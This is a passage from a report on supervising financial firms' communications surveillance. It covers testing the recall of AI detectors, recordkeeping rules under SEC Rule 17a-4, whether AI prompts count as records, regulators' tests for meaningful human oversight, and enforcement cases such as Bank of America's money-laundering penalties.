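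| Who makes the final decision | Recall with active learning | Recall with aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software alone | 97.2% | 88% |

People had to read 34,409 of the 45,004 documents for the classifier to reach 97.2%. But another classifier, trained on only 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, roughly matched aiR. Cormack and Grossman developed that method, so they too have an interest in the result, but their objection to the original comparison is still sound. A surveillance team would make the same mistake if it compared a language model working alone with a classifier whose alerts people had filtered.

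The expert's judgments are also open to question. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert marked relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers marked relevant. Their overlap was 0.32. Some of the reviewers' apparent misses may therefore reflect a different reading of the instructions. An earlier paper, *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017), discussed a claim that 65% recall and 65% precision is a practical ceiling because people agree with each other no more than that. Even a single expert's judgments of the same records at different times had overlaps of only 0.60 to 0.81.

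The Redgrave expert also changed some decisions after seeing aiR's reasoning, moving ten documents from irrelevant to relevant and six from irrelevant to borderline. Cameron points out that if these changes were right, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. If they were wrong, aiR's reasoning had led the expert to abandon correct answers. The study could not show which had happened, because no second expert checked the changes and nobody tested whether aiR's reasoning could also lead the expert to reverse a "relevant" decision.

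A surveillance team faces the same problem when it prepares seeded messages or judges a sample. It should have two investigators decide separately which messages are relevant, with access to trading records, before either sees the AI's reasoning. It can then report recall under both a strict and a broad definition of relevance. Suppose both investigators call 70 test messages relevant, and only one calls another 15 relevant. If the detector catches 63 of the 70 and 6 of the 15, its recall is 90% on the agreed messages and 81% on all 85. Managers can see from the gap how much the result depends on judgement.

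### Override rates, time per alert and backlogs

Surveillance teams collect many figures automatically, but these figures cannot measure recall. They are most useful for deciding where to use the four tests.

The override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. A low rate may mean that the software is good or that reviewers accept whatever it recommends. If the invented firm's software recommended closing all 8,000 alerts, a reviewer who agreed every time would be right 99.8% of the time and miss all 15 relevant ones. A supervisor should look more closely if the rate keeps falling while the software stays the same, or if one reviewer almost never overrides the software while colleagues with similar alerts often do. The firm could test whether reviewers check the recommendations by attaching wrong ones to some seeded messages.

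An unusually high rate of overrides or escalations is also worth checking. In the Irish project, one of four barristers was still marking over 85% of each batch relevant after the other three had run out of relevant documents. Harbison and colleagues found that such reviewers had often developed a broader idea of relevance and were not always wrong. The supervisor should read some of the disputed alerts before deciding who needs retraining.

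Average time per alert can hide careless review. A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on half the alerts and 230 seconds on the rest has the same average as one who spends two minutes on each. Short times are reasonable for newsletters, but suspicious when a reviewer closes a long conversation faster than anyone could read it, or spends as little time on messages about confidential deals as on disclaimers. Long times don't prove care, because the reviewer may have left the alert open while doing something else.

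A backlog shows whether the team is keeping up, and its age matters as much as its size. A backlog of 1,000 alerts is ten days' work for a team that closes 100 a day, but it may include a few alerts about confidential deals that have been waiting for months. If the backlog falls suddenly, the supervisor should check whether reviewers rushed, closed alerts in bulk, or benefited from a change in the threshold. For example, if the invented firm's team closed 10,000 alerts in 200 hours of work, it spent an average of 72 seconds on each instead of the usual two minutes.

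Re-reading a share of each reviewer's decisions is a more direct measure. Ahmadia and colleagues say that legal reviews commonly re-read 5% to 15% of decisions, and more for inexperienced reviewers. They suggest retraining or eventually removing reviewers whose decisions are overturned unusually often. But the Irish results suggest that a high overturn rate may partly reflect the checker's own view.

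### When to retest

A firm should retest before it adopts a new model version, edits the model's instructions, moves a threshold or changes its closure rules. It should also retest when the messages change, for instance after it adds a chat platform, a language or a business line. Between these events, it still needs to test regular samples to catch drift.

The most efficient way to compare the old and new versions is to run both on the same messages. Suppose the old version catches 150 of 200 known relevant messages and the new one catches 141. From the totals alone, the difference might look like chance. But suppose the new version missed 12 messages that the old one caught, and caught only 3 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 4% of the time. Reading the 12 missed messages may also show what went wrong, such as a failure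 to recognise promises written in Korean.

The test messages must not include any that the firm used to train or adjust the detector, since these would make it look better than it is. A set of only past alerts would favour detectors that resemble the one that raised them, so the firm should add relevant messages found in other ways, such as through complaints, tips and samples of unflagged messages.

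After the change, the firm should take new samples of unflagged messages and closed alerts and keep them separate from the old version's results. If it fixes a fault, it should test again, as Ahmadia and colleagues advise, instead of assuming the fix worked. It should also give reviewers a new set of seeded messages, because a model that writes more persuasive explanations could change their decisions even if its accuracy stays the same.

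## Keeping records that show a real review took place

A US broker-dealer must keep its business messages for at least three years, in a form that nobody can alter or that shows every alteration. The rules require much less detail about the review. A firm can comply without recording why a reviewer closed an alert, which version of the detector raised it or what an AI summary contained. A good record includes all three, so that another person could later work out how the reviewer reached the decision. Regulators have not settled whether firms must also keep their staff's prompts to AI tools and the responses.

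### What Rule 17a-4 requires

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires the firm to keep its messages, and any approvals of them, in an easily accessible place for the first two of the three years. The firm must also be ready to give the SEC, FINRA or a state securities regulator any electronically stored record immediately, according to the rule's text in the eCFR. A firm that needs three weeks to retrieve old chats from a former vendor would struggle to comply.

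The SEC once required firms to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM (write once, read many). In October 2022 it amended the rule to let firms instead use storage that allows changes, provided it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show each change or deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and must allow the firm to re-create the original. For example, if someone tried to change "this fund can't lose money" to "this fund rarely loses money" in a broker's email, WORM storage would prevent the change, while storage with an audit trail would allow it but keep the original wording and record who changed it.

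Whichever option the firm chooses, its system must automatically verify that records are stored completely and accurately, and it must have a backup or similar protection. A senior manager or an unaffiliated outside party must also sign an undertaking to give regulators the records if the firm fails to. The firm remains responsible for its records even when a vendor stores them.

These requirements protect the record from tampering but don't make it informative. If a reviewer writes only "no issue," preventing later edits doesn't give an examiner any more information.

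### Where the adviser rule differs

Investment advisers must keep messages for five years from the end of the fiscal year in which the last entry was made, according to the eCFR. An adviser whose fiscal year ends in December must therefore keep a February 10, 2026 email about a recommendation until the end of 2031, while a broker-dealer could delete it in February 2029.

The storage terms are looser because the rule requires neither WORM storage nor an audit trail, but advisers still need procedures that reasonably safeguard electronic records from loss and alteration and limit who can open them. Advisers must also keep their compliance policies from the past five years, any records of their annual review of those policies, and a record of each violation of their code of ethics and the action they took. If an alert reveals such a violation, the adviser must record it even if the firm has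 no other duty to document the alert.

Many firms are registered as both broker-dealers and advisers. SIFMA says these firms cannot in practice separate their broker-dealer messages from their adviser messages, so they keep everything for the longer period.

### What a review record should contain

The table lists what another person would need to reconstruct a decision at a broker-dealer. The required items come from Rule 17a-4 and FINRA's rule on evidence of review, described earlier.

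| Item | What to record | Required or good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The original, with attachments | Required |
| Context | The surrounding conversation the reviewer relied on | Good practice to link it to the alert; Rule 17a-4 already requires the firm to keep business messages |
| Why it was flagged | The matching phrase or the score | Good practice |
| Detector | Version, threshold and, for a language model, its instructions | Good practice |
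| AI summary or recommendation | The exact text, and whether the reviewer saw it before deciding | Good practice |
| What the reviewer opened | Trades, research, lists of confidential deals | Good practice |
| Reviewer and date | Name and date | Required; the time of day is good practice |
| Decision and escalation | Close or escalate, to whom, and the outcome | Required for action on a significant regulatory issue; otherwise good practice |
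| Reason | The innocent explanation considered and how the reviewer checked it | Good practice |

Two of the good-practice items, AI output logs and model versions, are among the steps that FINRA suggests firms consider.

Software can fill in most of the table, but the reviewer still has to write the reason. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for the invented firm's 10,000 monthly alerts would add 83 hours, or a quarter of its current review time. The firm could reasonably accept a standard reason for newsletters and ask for a written one when an alert concerns confidential deals or customers' money.

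Records of what a reviewer opened are more useful for detecting a poor review than for confirming a good one. A reviewer can open a client's trades without understanding them. But the firm has found a problem if the reviewer gave the reason "client did not trade" and the log shows that they never opened the trades.

The firm should also save a copy of any information that may change. A list of confidential deals can change daily, so a link to the current list would not show what the reviewer saw. Archived messages don't change, so a link to them is enough and avoids another copy of sensitive material.

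### A weak and a strong record of the same alert

Suppose the bond trader from the first section wrote "Keep this between us, the deal prices Thursday" at 10:12 on Tuesday, October 6, 2026. Two firms could record the review as follows.

| | Weak record | Strong record |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Chat 48213 | Chat 48213 and the 14 messages around it, from 09:58 to 10:31 |
| Why flagged | Not recorded | Classifier version 4.2, score 0.62, threshold 0.5 |
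| AI output | Not recorded | Summary: "Trader tells client when deal prices." Recommendation: close. Shown after the reviewer's first decision, which was also to close |
| Opened | Not recorded | Whole conversation, issuer's announcement, that day's list of confidential deals, client's trades for October 1–7 |
| Reviewer and time | Reviewer 12, October 7 | Reviewer 12, October 7, opened 15:14, decided 15:20 |
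| Decision | Closed | Closed, not escalated |
| Reason | "No issue" | "Issuer announced the deal and Thursday pricing at 08:30, before the chat. 'Between us' refers to the size of the client's own order, mentioned at 10:09. Client made no trades in the issuer's bonds before 08:30." |

Both reviewers were right to close the alert. The weak record may satisfy FINRA's rule, because it identifies the message, reviewer and date, and the firm had no significant issue to act on. But that record would look the same if the reviewer had clicked "close" without reading anything. With the strong record, a supervisor can look up the announcement and check that it came out at 08:30. If it had come out at 18:30 instead, the supervisor would discover that closing the alert was a mistake.

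A firm can easily test its records by giving a colleague 20 of them with the decisions removed and asking what the reviewer probably decided and why. If the colleague often can't tell, the recorded reasons are too vague.

An alert that software closes needs a different record. That record should identify the closure rule and its version, include the information the software used, and state that no person read the alert. Entering a supervisor's name as the reviewer would make the record false.

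### AI prompts and responses

Saurack (2026) explains in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* that neither the SEC nor FINRA has said whether a prompt to an AI tool, or the tool's response, is a record under Rule 17a-4. The rule covers "communications" that a firm sends and receives about its "business as such", and the SEC has never clearly defined either term.

In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to write a supervisory procedure and keeps no record of the exchange. The procedure lacks key elements, and FINRA asks who wrote it.

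The main argument against treating the exchange as a record is that a prompt resembles a search query or a spreadsheet command, which firms do not generally keep as communications. The procedure also concerns compliance, which is arguably separate from the business of trading securities.

The most persuasive argument on the other side is that the lost exchange could have shown whether the officer gave the tool the right facts and checked its answer, which an examiner would want to know. Two other arguments are weaker. One is that a prompt goes to an AI company whose employees may read it, but the same reasoning would cover search queries. The other is that FINRA already holds firms responsible for AI-generated communications, but its guidance on this concerns messages that reach the public, so it does not settle the status of an employee's private drafting session.

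Law firms mostly advise caution. Shumaker's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* recommends treating logs as records when a firm uses AI for supervision, recommendations or dealings with customers. *How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* (Kumayama, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues that text that stays inside an application is probably not a communication, but becomes one if someone sends it. The table applies these views to common cases at a broker-dealer.

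| AI output | Likely status under Rule 17a-4 | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer to a customer about an investment | Record | Keep |
| Email about a trade that AI drafted and a broker sent | Record | Keep the sent version |
| The prompts and drafts behind that email | Unsettled | Keep if the email makes a recommendation |
| Meeting summary that nobody sent | Probably not a communication | Keep if the firm relies on it |
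| Meeting summary about a client's investments, sent by email | Record | Keep |
| Language model's assessment of an alert | Unsettled | Keep with the review record |

The last row matters most for surveillance. If a firm relies on a tool's log as evidence that the tool reviewed a message, it needs the log whether or not the log counts as a communication. Keeping these outputs is also easier than arguing about their status, provided staff use approved tools that save the exchanges. A ban on personal accounts will need the same checks as a ban on personal texting.

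### Checking an AI summary of a meeting

Many advisers now use AI notetakers, which transcribe a meeting and write a summary. Some of these tools email the summary to participants automatically, so a client may receive an error before anyone at the firm has seen it. In InvestmentNews' *AI meeting notetakers spark hidden compliance risks for RIAs* (2026), the compliance lawyer Leila Shaver says that a person must review such summaries before they go out, and that the SEC has required human review of anything made with AI. Neither of the recordkeeping rules described above requires such review, but it is still sensible to review a summary before sending it.

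Suppose a client says, "I wouldn't put fifty thousand into that fund until I've talked to my wife," and the summary says, "Client will invest $50,000 after speaking to spouse." The summary gets the amount right but records the client's reluctance as a plan. If the adviser later makes the investment, the firm's record will appear to show that the client consented.

Before a firm keeps a summary as its account of a meeting, someone who attended should compare it with the transcript, and with the recording where the transcript is unclear. That person should check:

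- who was present, and who said what;
- names, amounts, prices and dates;
- whether each instruction was firm, conditional or only a question;
- what the adviser recommended, and which risks and costs the adviser mentioned;
- any complaint or objection, which a summary may soften or leave out.

The adviser who ran the meeting knows best what happened but may prefer a flattering version. A compliance reviewer should therefore compare a sample of summaries with the recordings, particularly after meetings about complex products or with vulnerable clients. The firm should keep the AI's original text as well as the corrected version, and shouldn't delete the recording or transcript until someone has finished the check. If it keeps only the summary, nobody can later tell whether a mistake came from the client, the adviser or the software.

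### Who may change a detector

A review record is of limited use if the firm can't explain how its detector worked that day. If the invented firm had raised its classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 on October 5, the trader's message, which scored 0.62, would not have become an alert. An examiner who found the message in 2028 would want to know who changed the threshold and why.

Rule 17a-4 requires a broker-dealer to keep each version of its compliance and supervisory manuals until three years after it stops using that version. If the manual contains the word list or the threshold, each revision is a record. The rule also covers reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts. If a system change within the past 18 months means the firm can't reproduce an old report, it must be able to give regulators the settings that produced it. The rule has no equivalent for communications detectors,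 but a firm could adopt the same standard for them. Saurack recommends keeping version histories and audit trails for any AI used in supervision.

Saved settings may not be enough to repeat a language model's assessment of an alert, because the vendor can withdraw the version that made it. The firm should therefore save the model's output at the time it assesses each alert.

Anyone on the surveillance team should be able to propose a change to the word lists, thresholds, model instructions or closure rules, but someone else should approve it. At a broker-dealer, the approver should be a principal, because FINRA holds the supervisor responsible for the tool's criteria. Technical staff can then make the change. Heads of the desks under surveillance should have no access to the settings. They can explain that "kill the order" is ordinary trading language, but they shouldn't be able to remove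 the phrase from the word list.

Changes that reduce what reviewers read deserve more scrutiny than changes that add to it. If traders start using a new code word, an analyst should be able to add it to the list the same day and get approval afterwards. Deleting a word, raising a threshold or widening a closure rule should wait for testing and approval. An edit to a model's instructions can have either effect, so the firm should treat it as a reduction until tests show otherwise.

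A log entry for the threshold change might read:

- **Change:** classifier version 4.2, all desks, threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.
- **Proposed by and reason:** surveillance analyst, to reduce the backlog.
- **Test:** on one month's messages, alerts fell from 10,000 to 2,000 and estimated relevant alerts from 150 to 90.
- **Decision:** rejected by the principal on October 2, because the change would lose about 60 relevant alerts a month to save 267 hours of review.
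- **Alternative:** raise the threshold only for staff with no clients and no access to inside information, and test again.

For an approved change, the entry should also give the exact time it took effect, how to reverse it, and when the firm will check the results. Rejected proposals are worth keeping because they show that approval is more than a formality. The firm should compare the live settings with the log each month, since an administrator may have changed something without recording it. Vendor updates need entries too, so the contract should require the vendor to give advance notice.

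### The dispute over what firms must keep

In an October 2025 letter, SIFMA asked the SEC to narrow all of these retention duties. Under its draft for broker-dealers, firms would have to keep written messages that relate substantively to the securities business and pass between registered staff and customers, prospective customers or other broker-dealers, as well as some messages among registered staff. They would no longer have to keep AI-generated transcripts and summaries of meetings, text in shared documents, emoji reactions or logistical messages such as "I am running late". SIFMA would also exclude what staff type into AI tools and what the tools produce, arguing that these are not communications between people. Firms would keep all messages still covered by the rules for three years.

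The letter also proposes a safe harbour. A firm with policies reasonably designed to retain the required messages would not violate the rule merely because some were missing.

*Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026), by the Investment Adviser Association and the Investment Company Institute, supports the safe harbour. The two associations repeat SIFMA's criticism of the off-channel penalties. They also argue that large volumes of preliminary internal messages can obscure the important ones, and that every extra record increases the damage a data breach could do. Both points have some force. Word-for-word transcripts of every client meeting, for example, would be valuable to a thief.

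The case for broad retention is that misconduct often comes to light long after people have written about it, and investigators then need the messages. Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025) notes that some at the SEC may resist SIFMA's proposal for that reason.

In a current lawsuit, the SEC alleges that representatives of the broker-dealer Arete Wealth Management recommended an oil and gas investment that proved to be a fraud, and used text messages to hide their approaches to investors. In February 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the recordkeeping claim and rejected Arete's argument that the phrase "business as such" is unconstitutionally vague. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) reports that the judge saw the texts as plainly about a broker-dealer's business. The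 judge dismissed one of the SEC's fraud theories, and the remaining allegations are unproven.

The case supports keeping texts with customers, which SIFMA would still require, more strongly than it supports keeping every internal message. But SIFMA's draft has gaps that could matter to surveillance. Read literally, it covers only internal messages sent to more than one registered person, so a firm might not have to keep a research analyst's private tip to a single salesperson. It might also exclude a chatbot's messages to customers, because a chatbot is not a registered person. Even an emoji can matter, such as when a client answers "Shall I buy before Thursday?" with a thumbs-up.

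SIFMA replies that firms would still have to supervise their staff and could keep more than the minimum. That is true, but a firm that deleted messages soon after screening them could not run a new detector on old messages or read a trader's past chats after a tip. It would also need software to decide which messages to keep, and it could not recover a message that the software deleted by mistake, whereas a message that a detector misses is still in the archive.

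The wording of the safe harbour probably matters more than the list of exclusions. SIFMA's draft protects a firm that has "established and maintained" suitable policies. JPMorgan also had a policy, but its senior supervisors ignored it. The adviser and fund associations point to an existing safe harbour for supervision as a model, which also requires a firm to have carried out its duties without reasonable cause to believe that staff were ignoring its procedures. A similar condition here would protect firms that make an honest effort, but not those that only write a policy.

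### Where the SEC's rulemaking stands

The SEC's July 2026 agenda lists separate projects for advisers and broker-dealers. According to K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026), the adviser project concerns the rule's "appropriate scope" and the burdens of keeping electronic communications. The broker-dealer project would clarify the phrase "business as such", and ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the SEC might remove it. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* (2026) gives October 2026 as the target date for both projects, though such dates are not binding.

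The adviser project is further along. On November 30, Corso (2026) reported that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose changes to reduce advisers' compliance burdens. The White House's regulatory office has up to 90 days to review a proposal, but it has usually reviewed the SEC's proposals much faster, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Several Rulemakings for Review* (2026). The commissioners then vote on whether to publish the proposal for comment, and would need to vote again to adopt it.

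As of early December, the SEC had not published the "business as such" proposal, and there was no public sign that it had gone to the White House. A different broker-dealer proposal, on recordkeeping for digital assets, cleared White House review on December 3 (Keely, 2026, *SEC Broker Crypto Rule Proposal Clears White House Review*).

Until the SEC adopts changes, firms must follow the existing rules. The SEC has brought no similar off-channel cases since January 2025, but FINRA fined a broker-dealer $750,000 over off-channel messages in January 2026. The SEC's current leaders may also leave before firms are allowed to discard today's records. A broker-dealer must keep a message sent in December 2026 until December 2029, almost a year after the next presidential term begins.

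## Judging whether human review is meaningful

An examiner can call a review meaningful if competent people have the information and time to disagree with the software, have the authority to act on that disagreement, and catch problems as a result. No financial regulator has written such a test for communications surveillance, but data protection law, the EU's AI Act and guidance from financial regulators in the UK, Singapore and Hong Kong contain similar criteria. In the enforcement cases below, competent people often never saw the activity because the firm had set its system to suit its staffing, closed alerts automatically or let them pile up. A reviewer's poor judgement of an alert was rarely the main failing.

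### What authorities ask of human oversight

The UK's FCA released the most recent guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on October 19. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, contacts with industry and AI testing programmes. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the guidance covers AI that staff use to support decisions, so it would apply to a tool that recommends closing alerts. In the FCA's view, firms that use AI safely clearly define who oversees it and what triggers an escalation. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that compliance, risk and audit staff need enough expertise to challenge the AI and enough authority to intervene.

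According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA also warns that adding a reviewer does not automatically reduce risk, and that manual checks can give firms false comfort while faults in the model remain. If a firm depends on people to stop bad outcomes, it should consider whether to change the model or how it uses the model. For example, if reviewers keep overriding the software's recommendations to close Korean-language alerts, the firm should fix how the software handles Korean rather than present the overrides as proof that its oversight works.

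The examples create no new requirements, and firms can apply them in proportion to their size and risks. But the underlying rules are binding, including senior managers' duty to take reasonable steps to control risks in their areas. The Prudential Regulation Authority also supervises banks, and its statement on managing model risk has applied since May 2024. Addleshaw Goddard describes that statement as a live expectation with "enforcement bite".

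Data protection law sets a narrower test of whether a person took part in a decision that seriously affects someone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token human involvement is not enough to avoid this restriction. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

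The EU's Court of Justice widened the restriction in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a German credit-scoring company. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a bank could breach the restriction if a disciplinary panel dismissed a trader largely because a surveillance system gave the trader a high risk score.

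The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on February 5, 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK now permits most such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data. The firm must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

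These laws cover employees' data, but they apply this test only to significant decisions, such as firing a broker. Closing an alert about a broker usually doesn't count, because the broker loses nothing. The test therefore mainly protects people whom the firm wrongly accuses, and a firm could comply fully with the GDPR and still miss most of the misconduct in its archive. Securities regulators also worry about misconduct that the firm wrongly dismisses.

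Uber removed several drivers from its app for suspected fraud and said that its staff had been involved in the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. A surveillance team that refers cases for discipline should expect the same scrutiny, and would need to show what its investigator examined and what the employee had a chance to explain.

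### The EU AI Act and guidance in Asia

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system.

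The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers. A classifier or language model that checks staff messages for misconduct could well fit that description. A firm might claim the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but it does not cover systems that profile people, and a risk score for each trader looks a lot like profiling. An ordinary word list probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

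The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses on this list. An examiner therefore shouldn't judge reviews from early 2026 by Article 14, although the abilities it lists are a useful guide to what an overseer needs.

Regulators in Singapore and Hong Kong have relied on guidance. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, under which it would expect controls that include human oversight. MAS guidelines are not law, but a firm's failure to follow them can affect how MAS rates its risk.

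Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular on generative AI language models in November 2024, effective immediately. The SFC treats investment advice, recommendations and research as high-risk uses, and expects a person to check the model's output for accuracy before it reaches the user. In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority had asked the banks it supervises to keep a person involved in the early stages of using generative AI with customers. Both circulars mainly concern what customers receive, so they support human checks on a chatbot's advice more directly than human checks on a trader's chats.

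| Source | Binding? | When it applies | Does it reach staff surveillance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA examples, UK | No, but they illustrate binding rules | Since October 2026 | Yes, if staff use AI to support decisions |
| GDPR Article 22, EU | Yes | Since May 2018 | Only for decisions that significantly affect someone, such as dismissal |
| Data (Use and Access) Act, UK | Yes | This part since February 2026 | As for the GDPR, with more automation allowed |
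| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, EU | Yes, for high-risk systems | Originally August 2026; postponement proposed | Probably, for AI that monitors workers' behaviour |
| MAS guidelines, Singapore | No | Proposed in November 2025 | Potentially, because they cover a firm's AI generally |
| SFC circular, Hong Kong | Not law, but a supervisory expectation | Since November 2024 | Not its main subject |

None of these texts applies to a US broker-dealer with no business abroad. They are still useful to its examiners because FINRA does not fully describe what adequate review involves. It makes a principal responsible for review and says that merely opening a message is not sufficient.

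### Five tests an examiner can use

Nearly all of these texts include competence and authority, and the EU data protection guidelines add information as a test. None of them sets a reading time, but a reviewer needs enough time to consider all the relevant data. The fifth test, effect, follows from the FCA's concern with outcomes and is needed because a reviewer could satisfy the other four tests and still catch nothing.

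| Test | Evidence to request | What a nominal check looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reviewers' experience, languages and training; their scores on seeded messages, by type of misconduct | Contractors pass an annual quiz but have never seen a real case of leaked research |
| Information | A live demonstration of what the reviewer sees; logs of which trades and messages reviewers opened | The reviewer sees an AI summary and a "close" button, and must ask another team for trading data |
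| Time | Time on each alert, set against its length and subject; daily targets; age of the backlog | Reviewers close long conversations in seconds, or clear 2,000 old alerts the day before an examination |
| Authority | Alerts where a reviewer overruled the software or a senior employee, and what happened next; who sets the reviewer's pay | Reviewers can escalate, but a sales manager decides whether the case goes any further |
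| Effect | Seeded messages where the software is wrong; blind re-reading of closed alerts; changes the firm made as a result | Reviewers agree with the software almost every time, and nobody has checked whether they should |

The examiner should choose the alerts, because a firm will offer its best work. The examiner can ask for 30 alerts closed on a specific date, including some about confidential deals, with everything the reviewer saw. The examiner can then ask one of the reviewers to work through a new alert aloud. If the reviewer immediately looks up when the firm published its research, that is better evidence of meaningful review than a training certificate.

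A firm's written procedures can overstate how much authority its analysts have. The procedures may allow any analyst to escalate any message, but an analyst whose last three escalations about a top salesperson led to no action will probably stop sending them. The examiner should trace several escalations to their outcomes and talk to the analysts without their managers present.

The best evidence that human review has an effect comes from adding test messages with deliberately wrong AI recommendations to the review queue and checking whether reviewers correct them. A firm that has never run such a test may have excellent reviewers but cannot show it, because the override rate alone is not enough evidence.

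### Settlements over email review

FINRA has punished firms whose email review looked complete in their procedures but missed much of the email. In 2009 it fined MetLife Securities and three affiliates $1.2 million in total. Their procedures required supervisors to review brokers' emails with the public, but the system relied on brokers to forward them, so a broker with something to hide could withhold an email. However competent the supervisors were, they fail the information test because the brokers under review decided which emails to show them.

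LPL Financial had the same weakness on a much larger scale. FINRA fined the brokerage $7.5 million in 2013 over 35 failures in its email systems. Over four years LPL did not supervise 28 million emails, roughly 19,000 a day, that its independent-contractor brokers sent and received under their own business names. Over seven years it also failed to keep and review 3.5 million Bloomberg messages. FINRA found that LPL had grown quickly without spending enough on its email systems, and that it made misstatements during the investigation. LPL also had to set up a $1.5 million fund for customers whose claims might have suffered because it had not produced emails.

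Both settlements concern messages that never reached a reviewer. A firm would be harder to discipline merely for a small sample or a poor word list, since FINRA doesn't prescribe what percentage of messages to review or which words to search for. An examiner would have a better case if the firm had read less than its own procedures required, or had kept using a word list after learning that it missed obvious complaints. The use of an unqualified reviewer is easier to challenge because FINRA expects firms to be able to demonstrate their reviewers' knowledge and training.

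The most detailed recent findings on unread alerts and backlogs come from anti-money-laundering work. The duties there differ from those in communications surveillance, but the process is similar.

### Bank of America

On October 13, 2026, two US authorities penalised Bank of America over its controls on money laundering. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, assessed $1.2 billion, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assessed $750 million. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) reports that FinCEN credited the OCC payment against its own penalty, so the two penalties total $1.2 billion. The bank also paid $11.7 million to the Treasury's sanctions office in a separate settlement.

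The case is good evidence of how a large institution can employ many reviewers and still keep suspicious activity away from them. It did not concern staff communications, and it is not evidence about language models, because the systems involved applied rules, thresholds and risk weights.

One cause was the alert thresholds, which for years kept so much out of the queue that it looked manageable. Legal 500 reports that FinCEN found management had focused on resources instead of fixing the faults, and that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. When the bank lowered its thresholds, it expected the number of investigations to double and to need about 750 more staff.

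The bank also reused past clearances to suppress new alerts. A customer whom an analyst has already cleared may well be harmless, but if the clearance was wrong, suppression can also hide later alerts that a reviewer might have caught. A surveillance team takes the same risk if it mutes alerts on a sender after closing one. Suppose a salesperson leaks research six times and each leak raises an alert. If reviewers recognise 80% of relevant alerts and make their mistakes independently, they have a better than 99.9% chance of catching at least one of the six. If closing the first alert suppresses the other five, the chance falls to 80%. Real mistakes are not fully independent, so the true gap would be smaller.

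Alerts that did get through often waited for review. The bank had a backlog of 200,000 unassigned alerts. If each took ten minutes, clearing them would occupy about 19 full-time reviewers for a year, while new alerts kept arriving. Alerts can also become much less useful as they age, and the Treasury said the bank's late reports were of limited use to law enforcement.

Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reports that the OCC found the bank had filed no report for 18% to 44% of potentially suspicious activity. Some of this activity went unreported because the automated systems did not create a case, and some because the bank had too few investigators to handle the cases that were created. A firm that fixed only its staffing would still miss the activity its software had not flagged. The OCC also criticised the bank's training and escalation procedures.

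The bank's validation reports repeatedly identified badly set risk weights, yet when the bank recalibrated them in 2021, it lowered the weights overall and treated some loss of suspicious activity reports as "permissible". Any system that leaves activity unread will miss some cases, but for most of the period the bank had no objective limit on misses, so the limit depended in practice on how many cases its staff could handle. FinCEN also said that compliance staff recommended dropping a customer and that others softened the recommendation to protect revenue. The reviewers had noticed the problem but lacked the authority to act on it.

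Bank of America admitted that it wilfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, and failed to report more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions on time, according to Mundo Now's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). Suspicious transactions are not necessarily criminal. FinCEN ordered the bank to have a third party help it search past transactions for unreported activity and to undergo an independent review focused on certain high-risk areas.

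The size of the penalty partly reflects how long the problem lasted. The OCC (2024) issued a cease-and-desist order against the bank in December 2024 for deficiencies that included failing to file reports on time. More than a year later, regulators still found suspicious activity that was not reaching investigators.

### Other cases of alerts that nobody read

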